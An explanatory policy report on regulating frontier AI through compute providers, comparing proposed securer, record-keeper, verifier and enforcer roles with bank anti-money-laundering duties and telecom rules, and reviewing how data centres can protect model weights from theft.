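# Compute providers as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers in AI regulation

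## What is a compute provider, and why would a regulator work through one?

A compute provider is a firm that provides large-scale computing power for artificial intelligence, whether it rents that power to customers or uses it in-house. A few such firms own most of the machines on which developers train and run the most capable AI systems. Some researchers have therefore suggested that governments could regulate AI partly through these firms, much as they regulate air travel partly through airlines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea at length, proposing that compute providers protect AI models from theft, keep records of who uses the machines, check that customers are doing what they say, and restrict access for customers who break the rules.

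### From the chip factory to the user

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms, computing power ("compute") and people who know how to combine them. The developer first trains a model. During training, software runs over a vast body of text, images or other data and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Training uses more compute than any other part of development. The developer then refines the model and deploys it, which means running copies of it to answer users' requests. Engineers call this inference. A single copy needs fairly little compute, but a popular service has to run many copies at once.

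Both kinds of work run on AI accelerators, chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs). Operators mount accelerators in servers, link the servers into clusters and house the clusters in data centres. Training a leading model uses thousands or tens of thousands of accelerators, and when Heim and colleagues wrote, those chips had to be close together. Such a site can cost several billion dollars. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that only around 140 data centres of the largest class, which draw more than about 100 megawatts, existed in 2023.

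Very few companies can make the chips. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to make roughly 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. TSMC is a foundry, which means it makes chips to other companies' designs. Most of the designs come from Nvidia, which had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote, although Google and Amazon have their own accelerators.

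The data-centre operator is next in the chain. It buys the chips and supplies the land, power, cooling and network connections, and it is the last firm in the chain that physically holds the chips. The AI developer runs its training and inference on the operator's machines, usually remotely. At the end of the chain, a user types a question into a chatbot, or another company builds the model into its own product.

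### Who the providers are

The largest operators are called hyperscalers. In the United States these are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and all except Meta rent out computing power as a business. The usual arrangement is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents raw capacity and runs its own software on it. Hyperscalers also use chips for their own work. Google, for example, divides its chips among cloud customers, its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and products such as search and advertising.

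Specialised AI clouds, or "neoclouds", such as CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Nscale, do little but rent out accelerators. They have grown very fast. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reports that CoreWeave went from almost no cloud revenue to more than $1.5 billion a quarter within two years.

A reseller rents out machines that belong to someone else. Even a firm as large as Microsoft acquires capacity from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI. One company can therefore hold the chips used in a training run while another holds the contract, and a rule that mentions only "the provider" would not make clear which of them has to act.

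Some AI developers own their data centres. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, owned most of the compute it used, and the laboratories inside Google and Meta largely use their parent companies' machines. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented their compute, OpenAI chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. The distinction between developers and compute providers has begun to weaken. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) lists SpaceX and Anthropic among the ten largest sellers of cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, using figures from the market analysts Synergy Research Group.

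Heim and colleagues preferred "compute provider" to "cloud provider" because "cloud" describes a business model, and they wanted to include firms that keep their chips for themselves. Otherwise an AI company could avoid the rules by calling its usage internal. Their definition applies to the legal entity that owns and operates the data centres, however many buildings they occupy. It excludes services that sell access to a ready-made model. For example, Amazon is a compute provider when it rents accelerators to a customer training a model, but not when it sells that customer access to a model someone else has trained.

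### Why computing power suits regulation

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can oversee AI more easily through compute than through data, algorithms or skilled people, because regulators can detect, measure and withhold compute, and because so few firms supply it.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need building permits and a great deal of electricity, and most are easy to find on satellite images. An owner might conceal one underground or inside another industrial site, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer built that way. The more serious difficulty is that finding the building reveals little about the work done inside it. Most data centres run AI alongside ordinary computing, and an outsider cannot tell the two apart, but the operator is much better placed to do so.

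Compute is also straightforward to withhold. Anyone who wants to use an accelerator must own or rent it, and whoever has possession of it can at least unplug it. A chip that is busy with one customer's calculation cannot do another's at the same time. Data and algorithms are harder to withhold because anyone with a copy can make more at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Trained models can also be copied, and a thief can run the stolen weights on a modest number of chips that nobody is likely to notice. Sastry and colleagues therefore think that rules on how companies use AI will not be enough for the gravest risks, and that governments also need some control over development while it still depends on large clusters.

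Compute can be measured numerically, unlike the talent of a research team. The amount used is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and the number of seconds they run. To illustrate with round figures, a cluster of 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and working at 40% of that speed, performs 8 × 10^18 operations per second. It would reach 10^25 operations in about two weeks. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) explains that this total is the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on a model.

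Finally, ownership of AI compute is concentrated and has become more so. Epoch AI estimates that the five US hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). These estimates are based on company disclosures and analysts' reports. They compare different chips by rated speed, which may not match real performance, and exclude chips smuggled into China. Nvidia's sales also suggest that ownership is concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the company has disclosed that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue.

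In the rental market, Amazon, Microsoft and Google took about 61% of spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Haranas. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put their share at 63% a year earlier. These figures are a rough guide at best to the market for AI compute, because they cover every kind of cloud service and AI accounts for only around a third of the total, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Still, a regulator who dealt only with the hyperscalers would reach most of the world's AI chips but miss a growing number of smaller providers.

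### Regulating through a third party

Governments do ask AI developers about their activities, but they then depend largely on what the developers choose to tell them. Heim and colleagues worry that companies have growing incentives to obscure the truth. A compute provider has its own information about the same activities, because it has to know how many chips a customer used, and for how long, to bill them. It usually serves several AI companies at once, and it can identify the few customers large enough to matter by the scale of their usage, without anyone having to investigate the rest.

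Providers also offer finer control than export restrictions, which are the main way governments have used chips to regulate AI so far. Heim and Egan's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* points out that a government can decide where an exporter may first ship a chip but has no direct control over where it goes afterwards. A cloud provider keeps the chip and can end a customer's access to it.

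Political scientists call a firm in this position a regulatory intermediary. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott and Levi-Faur, 2017) adds this third party to the usual view of regulation as a relationship between a regulator and the target of its rules. The intermediary stands between the two and may monitor the target, supply expertise or help to put the rules into practice.

Airlines are a familiar example. Aviation law requires them to maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding in specified circumstances. Government officers could do this themselves, but the airline already has the passenger's booking and controls who boards. Banks and telephone companies have similar duties. The airlines' four duties correspond closely to the roles Heim and colleagues propose for compute providers.

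Compute providers differ from airlines in ways that limit the comparison. Gate staff can match a face to a passport in seconds, but a compute provider generally does not read the code its customers run. An airline also depends little on any single passenger, while a large AI developer may well be among its provider's most valuable customers, or the two may be the same company. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal stress in *Enriching the RIT framework* that intermediaries have their own goals, and that it matters who selects them and how. Compute providers are candidates for the role because they own the machines, not because anyone selected them for their independence.

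### The four roles

The table below condenses the scheme that Heim and colleagues propose.

| Role | What the provider does | What this makes possible | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects buildings, hardware and networks, and with them the models and data they hold | Shared security standards for AI infrastructure | Preventing an intruder from copying a model's weights |
| Record keeper | Collects and retains high-level information on customers and their compute use | Insight into AI development, and tracing of responsibility after an incident | Identifying the firm that trained a model which later caused harm |
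| Verifier | Checks who customers are and whether their activity matches what they have reported | A test of compliance that does not rest on the developer's word alone | Confirming that a developer reported a training run above a legal threshold |
| Enforcer | Restricts or ends access to compute | Direct consequences for breaking the rules | Refusing capacity to a developer that lacks a required licence |

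A provider can keep records without reporting them to the government. In many cases, Heim and colleagues would have the provider release its records only when existing law requires it, such as under a warrant. For very large training runs, a regulator might instead always require a report. This choice determines how much a government learns about companies that are not suspected of wrongdoing.

Verification requires more of the provider than record keeping does. Suppose the law requires developers to notify the government before they train any model above a certain amount of compute. A developer uses more than that amount in total but gives no notice, and says it trained several small models rather than one large one. A record keeper would only keep the usage data, while a verifier would compare the data with the developer's account, ask for evidence and report any discrepancy to the regulator.

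Enforcement need not follow from that check, and Heim and colleagues think it crucial to keep the two roles distinct. A provider might cut off a customer because of intelligence from law enforcement agencies, even though its own checks had found nothing. It might also discover a violation and leave the regulator to deal with it while the customer's machines keep running. The separation is useful in practice because evidence of a breach may be ambiguous, and shutting down a large customer on such evidence would be a drastic step for a private company to take alone.

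The two roles can still work together. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes an arrangement in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would confirm the notification before granting access to the machines. The board considers this technically feasible but leaves the political obstacles for others to address.

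### How far the proposal reaches

Heim and colleagues limit their proposal to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Only a few companies can afford the compute for such models, so a university laboratory or a start-up renting a handful of GPUs would fall outside the scheme. This keeps the burden small but leaves some risks uncovered. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield note that AlphaFold 2, a specialised system for predicting protein structure, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. If a model trained with that little compute were dangerous, a compute threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many harmless models.

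Frontier developers probably do not account for most AI computing. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share at 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and thinks that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A provider would have to distinguish frontier developers from other customers doing AI work, some of it large-scale.

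Heim and colleagues describe their scheme as a conceptual model, not a policy blueprint ready for implementation. They think many countries need to adopt it, since developers could otherwise move their work to places with weaker oversight, but they leave most of the international law unexplored. They also do not mean it to replace rules on AI developers. For example, a provider can check whether a developer gave notice of a training run only if a law already requires that notice.

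## What have banks and telephone companies been made to do for regulators, and how well has it worked?

US banks have had to help the government detect crime since Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970. Despite its name, the act requires banks to tell the government about their customers. It mainly targets money laundering, the practice of passing the proceeds of crime through accounts and companies until the money looks legitimate. Banks handle these transactions, which the police generally do not see. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, collects the banks' reports, shares them with investigators and fines banks that neglect their duties.

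### What a bank has to do

When a trading company asks a US bank for an account, the bank must first establish who the customer is, a step bankers call "know your customer" (KYC). It records the company's name, address and tax number and checks them against documents or official records.

These details reveal little if the company is a shell with no business of its own, so the bank must also look for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. Under the current test, as described in National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule*, the bank must identify everyone who owns at least 25% of the company, directly or indirectly, and one person with significant responsibility for running it. If five partners own 20% each, the bank need only identify the manager. The bank must verify that the people it identifies are who they claim to be, but it can take the customer's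 word for who owns the company unless it has reason to doubt it.

Next, the bank judges how risky the customer is. A local bakery gets ordinary treatment. A company that handles a lot of cash, or whose owners live in a country with weak controls, gets enhanced due diligence. The bank asks for evidence of where the money comes from and reviews the account more often.

Once the account is open, the bank has to make two main kinds of report. It files a currency transaction report whenever a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whatever the reason. It files a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks wrong, for example when a small shop suddenly starts sending large sums abroad. Software usually picks out unusual transactions, and staff decide which to report. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report.

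Customers can evade a fixed threshold by splitting up their deposits. A customer with $27,000 in cash can deposit $9,000 on each of three days, and no single day's total will trigger a report. This is called structuring, and US law makes it a crime in itself. Banks add up a customer's cash transactions over each business day, across branches and accounts, which catches the simplest versions. They rely on staff and software to notice other cases, which they report by filing a suspicious activity report.

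The bank can also turn a customer away or close an account. It must block people on sanctions lists, but otherwise it largely decides for itself.

Investigators can also ask banks for information. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), law enforcement agencies made 1,065 requests in the year to September 2025, asking almost 14,000 institutions whether they had dealt with any of 6,883 suspects. The institutions reported 64,259 matches. Banks may also share their suspicions with one another, and more than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so. They seem to make modest use of this right, since about 1.4% of the year's suspicious activity reports mention such sharing.

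### The attempt to register owners

Shell companies remain a weak point. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required companies to tell FinCEN who their beneficial owners were, and FinCEN began collecting the information in early 2024. The scheme soon faced lawsuits. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all US companies, which removed about 99% of the entities that had been required to report, according to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress. Six federal agencies had been testing the register. Their searches fell sharply in October 2024 and stayed generally low, and three of them left the trial.

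FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026. It will also delete the information that US persons had already supplied, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Some foreign companies must still report their foreign owners, but Foley Hoag's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements For U.S. Companies* (2026) notes that they might avoid this by forming a company in the United States.

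Banks still have to ask their customers about ownership, but since February 2026 they have not had to repeat the check every time an existing customer opens another account. FinCEN proposed in November 2026 to write this change into the regulation, with comments due by 19 January 2027, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). A bank that doubts what a US company says about its owners has no federal ownership register to consult, and neither would a compute provider.

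### How countries put pressure on each other

Money launderers can move funds to wherever the rules are weakest. In 1989 the G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to promote common standards. Egan and Heim (2023) describe how it works in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, which looks to banking for lessons. FATF issues 40 recommendations, including some on KYC, and member countries put them into their own law. It cannot legislate or fine anyone, but it publishes lists of the countries that fall short of its standards.

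Countries on the "grey list" have promised to fix particular deficiencies within an agreed time and face extra monitoring until they do (FATF, 2026). FATF calls on its members to apply enhanced checks and countermeasures to the worst cases, which in August 2023 were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

Most of the pressure on a listed country comes from banks in other countries. A bank in London may treat a customer from a listed country as a higher risk, ask for more documents, delay payments or decline the business. This costs the listed country's companies money, which gives them a reason to press their government for reform. *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs, 2026) reports that in June 2026 FATF took Algeria and Namibia off the grey list because they had dealt with the deficiencies identified in their action plans, and added Bosnia and Herzegovina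 and Iraq. Governments evidently care about getting off the list, but it is harder to tell whether less money is laundered as a result, because a country can improve its laws and supervision without catching many more launderers.

FinCEN and its counterparts abroad exchange intelligence through the Egmont Group, a network of 182 members that operates alongside FATF's standards. In fiscal year 2025 FinCEN received 1,131 requests for information from foreign members and sent 1,115 responses.

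### What the reports achieve

US banks and other businesses filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's search portal to open only about 5.4% of the currency transaction reports filed from 2014 to 2023.

One reason there are so many reports is that the Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. With adjustment, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023. According to GAO, a threshold at that level would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. GAO recommends that FinCEN find ways to reduce the number of unused reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the administration was moving towards looser reporting requirements (Hill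 2026, *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*).

Investigators reasonably object to raising the threshold for cash reports in line with inflation. Figures from the IRS (2026), the US tax agency, show that the median amount on the cash reports its criminal investigators used was just over $12,000. Nearly half of the investigations they opened in fiscal year 2025 had a main suspect with a report below $20,000. A threshold that had kept up with inflation would have removed most of the reports they found useful, along with the millions they ignored, and nobody knows in advance which reports will matter.

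FinCEN has lowered the reporting threshold for cash in some places. In early September 2026 it renewed an order requiring money services businesses, such as currency exchanges and cheque cashers, to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more in parts of Texas and New Mexico. It also encouraged them to report customers who seemed to be arranging their transactions to stay below $1,000, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*.

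According to official figures, the FBI could link 38.8% of its active investigations of complex financial crime to a suspicious activity report or a currency transaction report, along with 47.6% of those in its programme against organised drug crime and 15.1% of those into international terrorism. A link doesn't necessarily show that the report was useful, because it may mean only that an agent who already had a suspect searched the database and found a routine cash report.

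A better test is how many investigations began with a report. In fiscal year 2025, 11.7% of new investigations by the tax agency's criminal investigators did. According to FinCEN, 89.3% of those cases started with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a currency transaction report. Most of the leads from reports therefore came from bank staff deciding that something looked wrong. Currency transaction reports prompted only about 1% of all the agency's new investigations, although they outnumbered suspicious activity reports by more than four to one. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank critical of the system, argues that the reports have become less valuable for four years in a row.

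The authorities recover very little criminal money. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that they seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal proceeds laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. The estimate is old, and laundered money is hard to measure because people hide it, but even if the true share were ten times higher, it would be only about 2%. The estimate also doesn't count the crimes that presumably never happen because the proceeds would be too hard to spend.

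The authorities do better when they learn of a particular theft quickly. A FinCEN programme works with foreign governments to freeze money stolen through online fraud. In fiscal year 2025 it received reports of $362.6 million in losses. Its partners froze half of that, and $95.5 million went back to the victims.

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that compliance cost financial institutions $40.7 billion in the US in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, so it may be too high. But FinCEN's budget for 2024 was only $229 million. The government bears a tiny part of the cost, so it has little financial reason to stop requiring reports that nobody reads.

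### When a bank does not do its job

Regulators failed to enforce the reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and compliance among banks was low. In 1985 they fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Egan and Heim write that reporting rose sharply afterward and customers became more evasive.

Fines have since grown much larger, but they have not solved the problem. In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the Bank Secrecy Act. It agreed to pay the Justice Department $1.89 billion, and its penalties from all agencies totaled $3.1 billion, according to Fortune (2024).

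TD Bank had a compliance programme that looked adequate on paper, but the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) reports that senior executives refused to let budgets rise from year to year, even as profits and risks grew. Between January 2018 and April 2024 the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. One of them gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards so that they would keep processing its deposits. A manager who noticed that scheme emailed a colleague: "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." Customers also put more than $5 billion of transactions through accounts that the bank had decided to close.

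Regulators and TD's own auditors had repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring over the previous decade, so the bank knew about the problems. Monitoring cost it money every year, while the penalty was uncertain and a long way off. A regulator that relies on an intermediary has to inspect what the intermediary actually does and act on problems in less than a decade. About 335,000 businesses file reports with FinCEN, which imposed only three civil penalties in fiscal year 2025, including its share of TD's, though prosecutors and other banking regulators also bring cases.

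### Customers whom nobody wants

Strict enforcement can also make banks too cautious. Suppose a bank earns $500 a year from a customer but spends $2,000 on enhanced checks. The bank loses money even if the customer is honest, and it risks a large fine if the customer is not. It therefore has a good commercial reason to drop the customer, and probably all similar ones. Charities that work in war zones and firms that send migrants' earnings home are among those that have complained about this practice, known as de-risking.

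US cannabis businesses have a similar problem. Recreational cannabis is legal in 24 states and the District of Columbia but illegal under federal law, and federal regulators leave banks to decide how much risk to accept. Only about 11% of insured banks and credit unions filed a suspicious activity report on a transaction involving a cannabis business in 2024, according to GAO figures in American Banker, and some of those may have handled only an occasional payment. Owners and managers told GAO that they and their employees also had trouble getting personal financial services. Cannabis is unusual because the business itself breaks federal law, but the employees who cannot get bank accounts have done nothing that the reporting rules were meant to catch.

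### Telephone companies

Heim and colleagues note that some governments also make communications companies keep records of their customers' activities for a fixed period. The European Union's 2006 Data Retention Directive required companies to keep details for between six months and two years of who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said.

The EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive in April 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but objected that the directive covered practically everyone, including people with no connection to any crime, and did too little to limit officials' access or keep the data secure. A rule that made compute providers keep detailed logs on all their customers might face similar objections. A rule that required only high-level records on a few very large customers would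 be easier to defend.

The court was right to worry about security, and the risk continues after a company hands its records to the government. The Treasury's inspector general found that FinCEN had not followed rules for managing the data that banks send it, according to FedScoop.

In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires phone companies to design their networks so that they can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The act does not give the police new authority to wiretap. A company does not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them.

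Confidential computing raises the same issue for compute providers. It runs code in a protected part of a chip that the provider cannot read. If a regulator will need information about the work done there, engineers may have to design the system from the start to supply it. They also have to protect what they build, because an intruder may be able to use the same access as the police.

US rules on robocalls (automated calls, many of them fraudulent) make phone companies into enforcers. A call often passes through several companies, and a fraudster needs only one careless company to let it into the network. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) therefore requires phone companies to register in a public database and describe how they keep illegal calls off their networks. They must also take steps to know which companies pass them traffic, and help trace suspicious calls to their source.

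If the FCC removes a phone company from the database, other phone companies have to stop accepting calls directly from it, which can put it out of business. Because the regulator makes the decision, none of them has to decide alone whether to cut off a paying customer. The arrangement would suit compute rather well, since computing capacity may also pass through several resellers before it reaches the user. Its weakness is that companies describe their own precautions, and a dishonest one can write a convincing description.

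### What carries over to compute

Compute regulators could avoid receiving more reports than they can read, because they would deal with so few providers and customers. If the threshold were high enough, a regulator might receive dozens of reports a year, and specialists could read every one. The cost should also be easier to bear, because identity checks would add very little to the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that the workloads Heim and colleagues have in mind would cost.

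The size of compute transactions also gives a regulator more time to act. A bank payment may take seconds to move money to another country. A large training run takes weeks on the provider's machines, so a provider that notices a problem early could still stop it.

Providers are unlikely to de-risk the largest AI developers, because no provider wants to lose them. TD Bank is a more relevant warning for these customers, since a provider might go easy on one that brings in a lot of revenue. If the rules reached smaller customers, providers might drop some of them. A foreign start-up with complicated ownership, for example, might cost more to check than it brought in.

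Structuring is also possible with compute, since a developer could divide a project among several accounts or providers. Each provider can add up the usage it sees, as banks do with cash, but can't see what the customer has bought elsewhere. US law explicitly permits banks to share information about suspected launderers. Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law might stop compute providers, which are also competitors, from doing the same.

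A compute threshold would also go out of date faster than the banks' $10,000 threshold, which inflation took decades to make far too low. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a threshold that covers the dangerous models one year may miss them a few years later. Egan and Heim want regular reviews for this reason. The history of the cash threshold suggests that such reviews will not happen unless the law requires them.

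The biggest difference between banks and compute providers is that banks have a clearer idea of what to look for. Money laundering is a legally defined crime that hides the proceeds of older crimes such as fraud, theft and drug dealing, and decades of prosecutions have shown banks what it looks like. Training a large AI model is usually legal, and there is no comparable body of cases to show providers which training runs should worry them. A rule requiring reports above a fixed amount of compute, like the one for cash, would be fairly easy to write. Telling providers what counts as suspicious would be much harder, yet in banking, suspicious activity reports have started most of the investigations that came from bank filings.

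## How far can a provider protect AI models from theft and attack?

Customers pay compute providers to keep thieves out of data centres, whereas banks and phone companies collect information on their customers for the government whether or not the customers like it. Heim and colleagues note that large providers already spend heavily on security for commercial reasons, and that some hold classified government data. They think the law may still have to require more, because a stolen model could harm people other than the provider and its customer.

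### What a thief gets

Training an AI model produces a set of weights, which the developer stores in computer files. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, explains that someone who copies the weights avoids the expense of training and the work of collecting data and refining algorithms. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

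Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses the weights. Developers find the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the weights.

The developer also loses control of a stolen copy. While a model runs on the developer's machines, the developer can watch for misuse and ban users. Many models also have safeguards trained into the weights, but *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, warns that a thief could remove these and share the unrestricted model. Nobody can recall it after that. RAND cites reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral in counting at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable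 models of its time leaked irreversibly.

Model weights are hard to steal partly because they are so large. The largest models take up terabytes, too much to memorise or to email unnoticed. The ideas behind a model are much easier to steal. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some can be revealed in a brief conversation or on a screen that somebody else can see. A provider can do little to prevent this, since the ideas are mostly in the developer's documents and its employees' heads.

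### Who guards what

Cloud companies divide security between themselves and their customers, an arrangement they call shared responsibility. The provider guards the premises with locks, cameras and staff. It updates the firmware (the basic software built into hardware), disposes of old equipment safely, and runs firewalls on the network. It also has to isolate customers from one another, so a company renting one part of a machine cannot read what another company stores there.

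The customer is responsible for the security of its accounts, staff, code and data. It decides which employees can open which files and trains them to recognise attempts to deceive them. Many providers supply security tools, such as encrypted storage and controls on incoming and outgoing network traffic, often at no extra charge, but the customer has to set them up properly.

Suppose a developer keeps a two-terabyte model on rented machines. An attacker phones one of its engineers, pretends to be from the IT department, and persuades the engineer to approve a login. The developer might have prevented this by requiring a physical security key, or limited the damage by restricting what the engineer could access. But this engineer can read the weights, or perhaps left a copy in a less protected folder after an experiment. RAND includes both social engineering and forgotten copies in its list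 of 38 ways to reach a model's weights. The provider's guards and firewalls have made no difference so far, because the attacker logged in through a customer's account.

The attacker now has to move the file out through the provider's network. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits. At a billion bits per second, the transfer takes about four and a half hours, so it could finish overnight. If the provider and developer have capped outgoing traffic at ten million bits per second, it takes about 18 days, which gives them time to notice the transfer, provided that someone is monitoring the traffic.

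It isn't obvious whether the provider or the developer should watch for theft. The provider can see a large data transfer, but only the developer knows whether it was planned. Theft should stand out during training, when Heim and colleagues expect a frontier model to exchange little data with the internet. It is harder to spot once the model is in service and constantly sending out answers.

A more capable attacker could target the provider's systems or staff instead of the engineer. The attacker could rent a server from the same provider, find a flaw in the software that separates customers, and use it to read the developer's data. Bribing a technician might also work. Either attack could succeed even if the developer had made no mistakes, and the developer would probably see nothing unusual in its logs. Confidential computing, which hides data even from the provider, should make such attacks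 harder.

### Five levels of security

The security a model needs depends on who is attacking. RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry, sorted attackers into five categories by their resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each. A system at a given level can probably stop attackers in the matching category and those below it.

RAND also listed measures a system would need at each level, and the table gives a few of them. The table's measures for the top level come from a more detailed document, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026).

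| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | An ordinary cloud data centre; multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Guarded premises and logged visitors; weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Searches for hidden devices; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
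| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their routine operations | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the target is a top priority | A network with no outside connections |

Requirements to guard against insiders begin only at SL3, so a developer could meet every requirement of SL2 and still lose its model to a disgruntled employee. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. The experts disagreed much more about the top two categories than about the rest. This is understandable, because states keep their methods secret and several interviewees said that the public never hears about most such attacks.

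The provider's share of the work grows at higher security levels. RAND accepts an ordinary cloud data centre as sufficient physical security for SL1, and a provider with guards and visitor controls would satisfy much of the physical part of SL2. By SL3, someone has to secure the whole supply chain, including the supply chain for air conditioning.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* goes much further. It requires the weights to be kept in an enclave, a closed-off part of the network that runs only the minimum of approved software, and restricts each enclave to a single facility. A physical limit on bandwidth is meant to prevent theft even if every other measure fails. Links between facilities pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product would not by itself expose the data. The building must keep in the faint electronic signals that a spy could use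 to reconstruct what the machines are doing.

A customer can't add these features to a data centre it rents. The provider has to plan for them when it builds, which may be years before anyone knows how dangerous the models inside will be. The features also conflict with selling online access to models, since it is hard to see how a company could run a public chatbot from a network with no outside connections. SL5 looks more practical for training, or for a model that the developer has decided not to release.

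Outsiders have no simple way to check a company's claim that it meets one of these levels. RAND describes its lists as guidance, not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and warns that judging whether a real system meets the requirements is difficult and even controversial. By the time of RAND's report, several developers had published policies promising stronger security for more dangerous models, but RAND found that these policies did not yet include concrete plans for achieving that security.

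RAND wrote its recommendations for AI developers, but a developer that rents its machines shares responsibility for security with its provider. It can't honestly claim SL3 or SL4 unless the provider has done its part, and it may have to take the provider's word for that. Independent testing would help. RAND calls for external reviews from SL2 onwards and, at SL3, for an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. A regulator that took the levels seriously would have to make sure such a team tested the provider's security as well as the developer's.

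### Does the verdict of 2024 still hold?

Heim and colleagues concluded that ordinary cloud security was probably good enough against most opportunistic attackers if the provider was careful and the customer followed best practice. They thought it almost certainly inadequate against well-resourced experts such as state-backed hacking groups. That level of security would be around SL2 on RAND's scale.

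The second half of this verdict was well supported at the time. RAND noted serious breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security, including US intelligence agencies and the hyperscalers Google and Microsoft. Intruders at Google could alter its source code, according to a 2010 report that RAND cites, and in 2022 a group called Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft. These two breaches suggest that a determined intruder can get into even a large provider, though neither was a theft of model weights.

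Little has suggested since then that the verdict on state-backed groups was too pessimistic. *AI Security Priorities* still describes protecting weights from the most capable attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that groups linked to Russia, China and other hostile states were using AI against critical infrastructure. Its head spoke of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents", according to ITPro's *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*.

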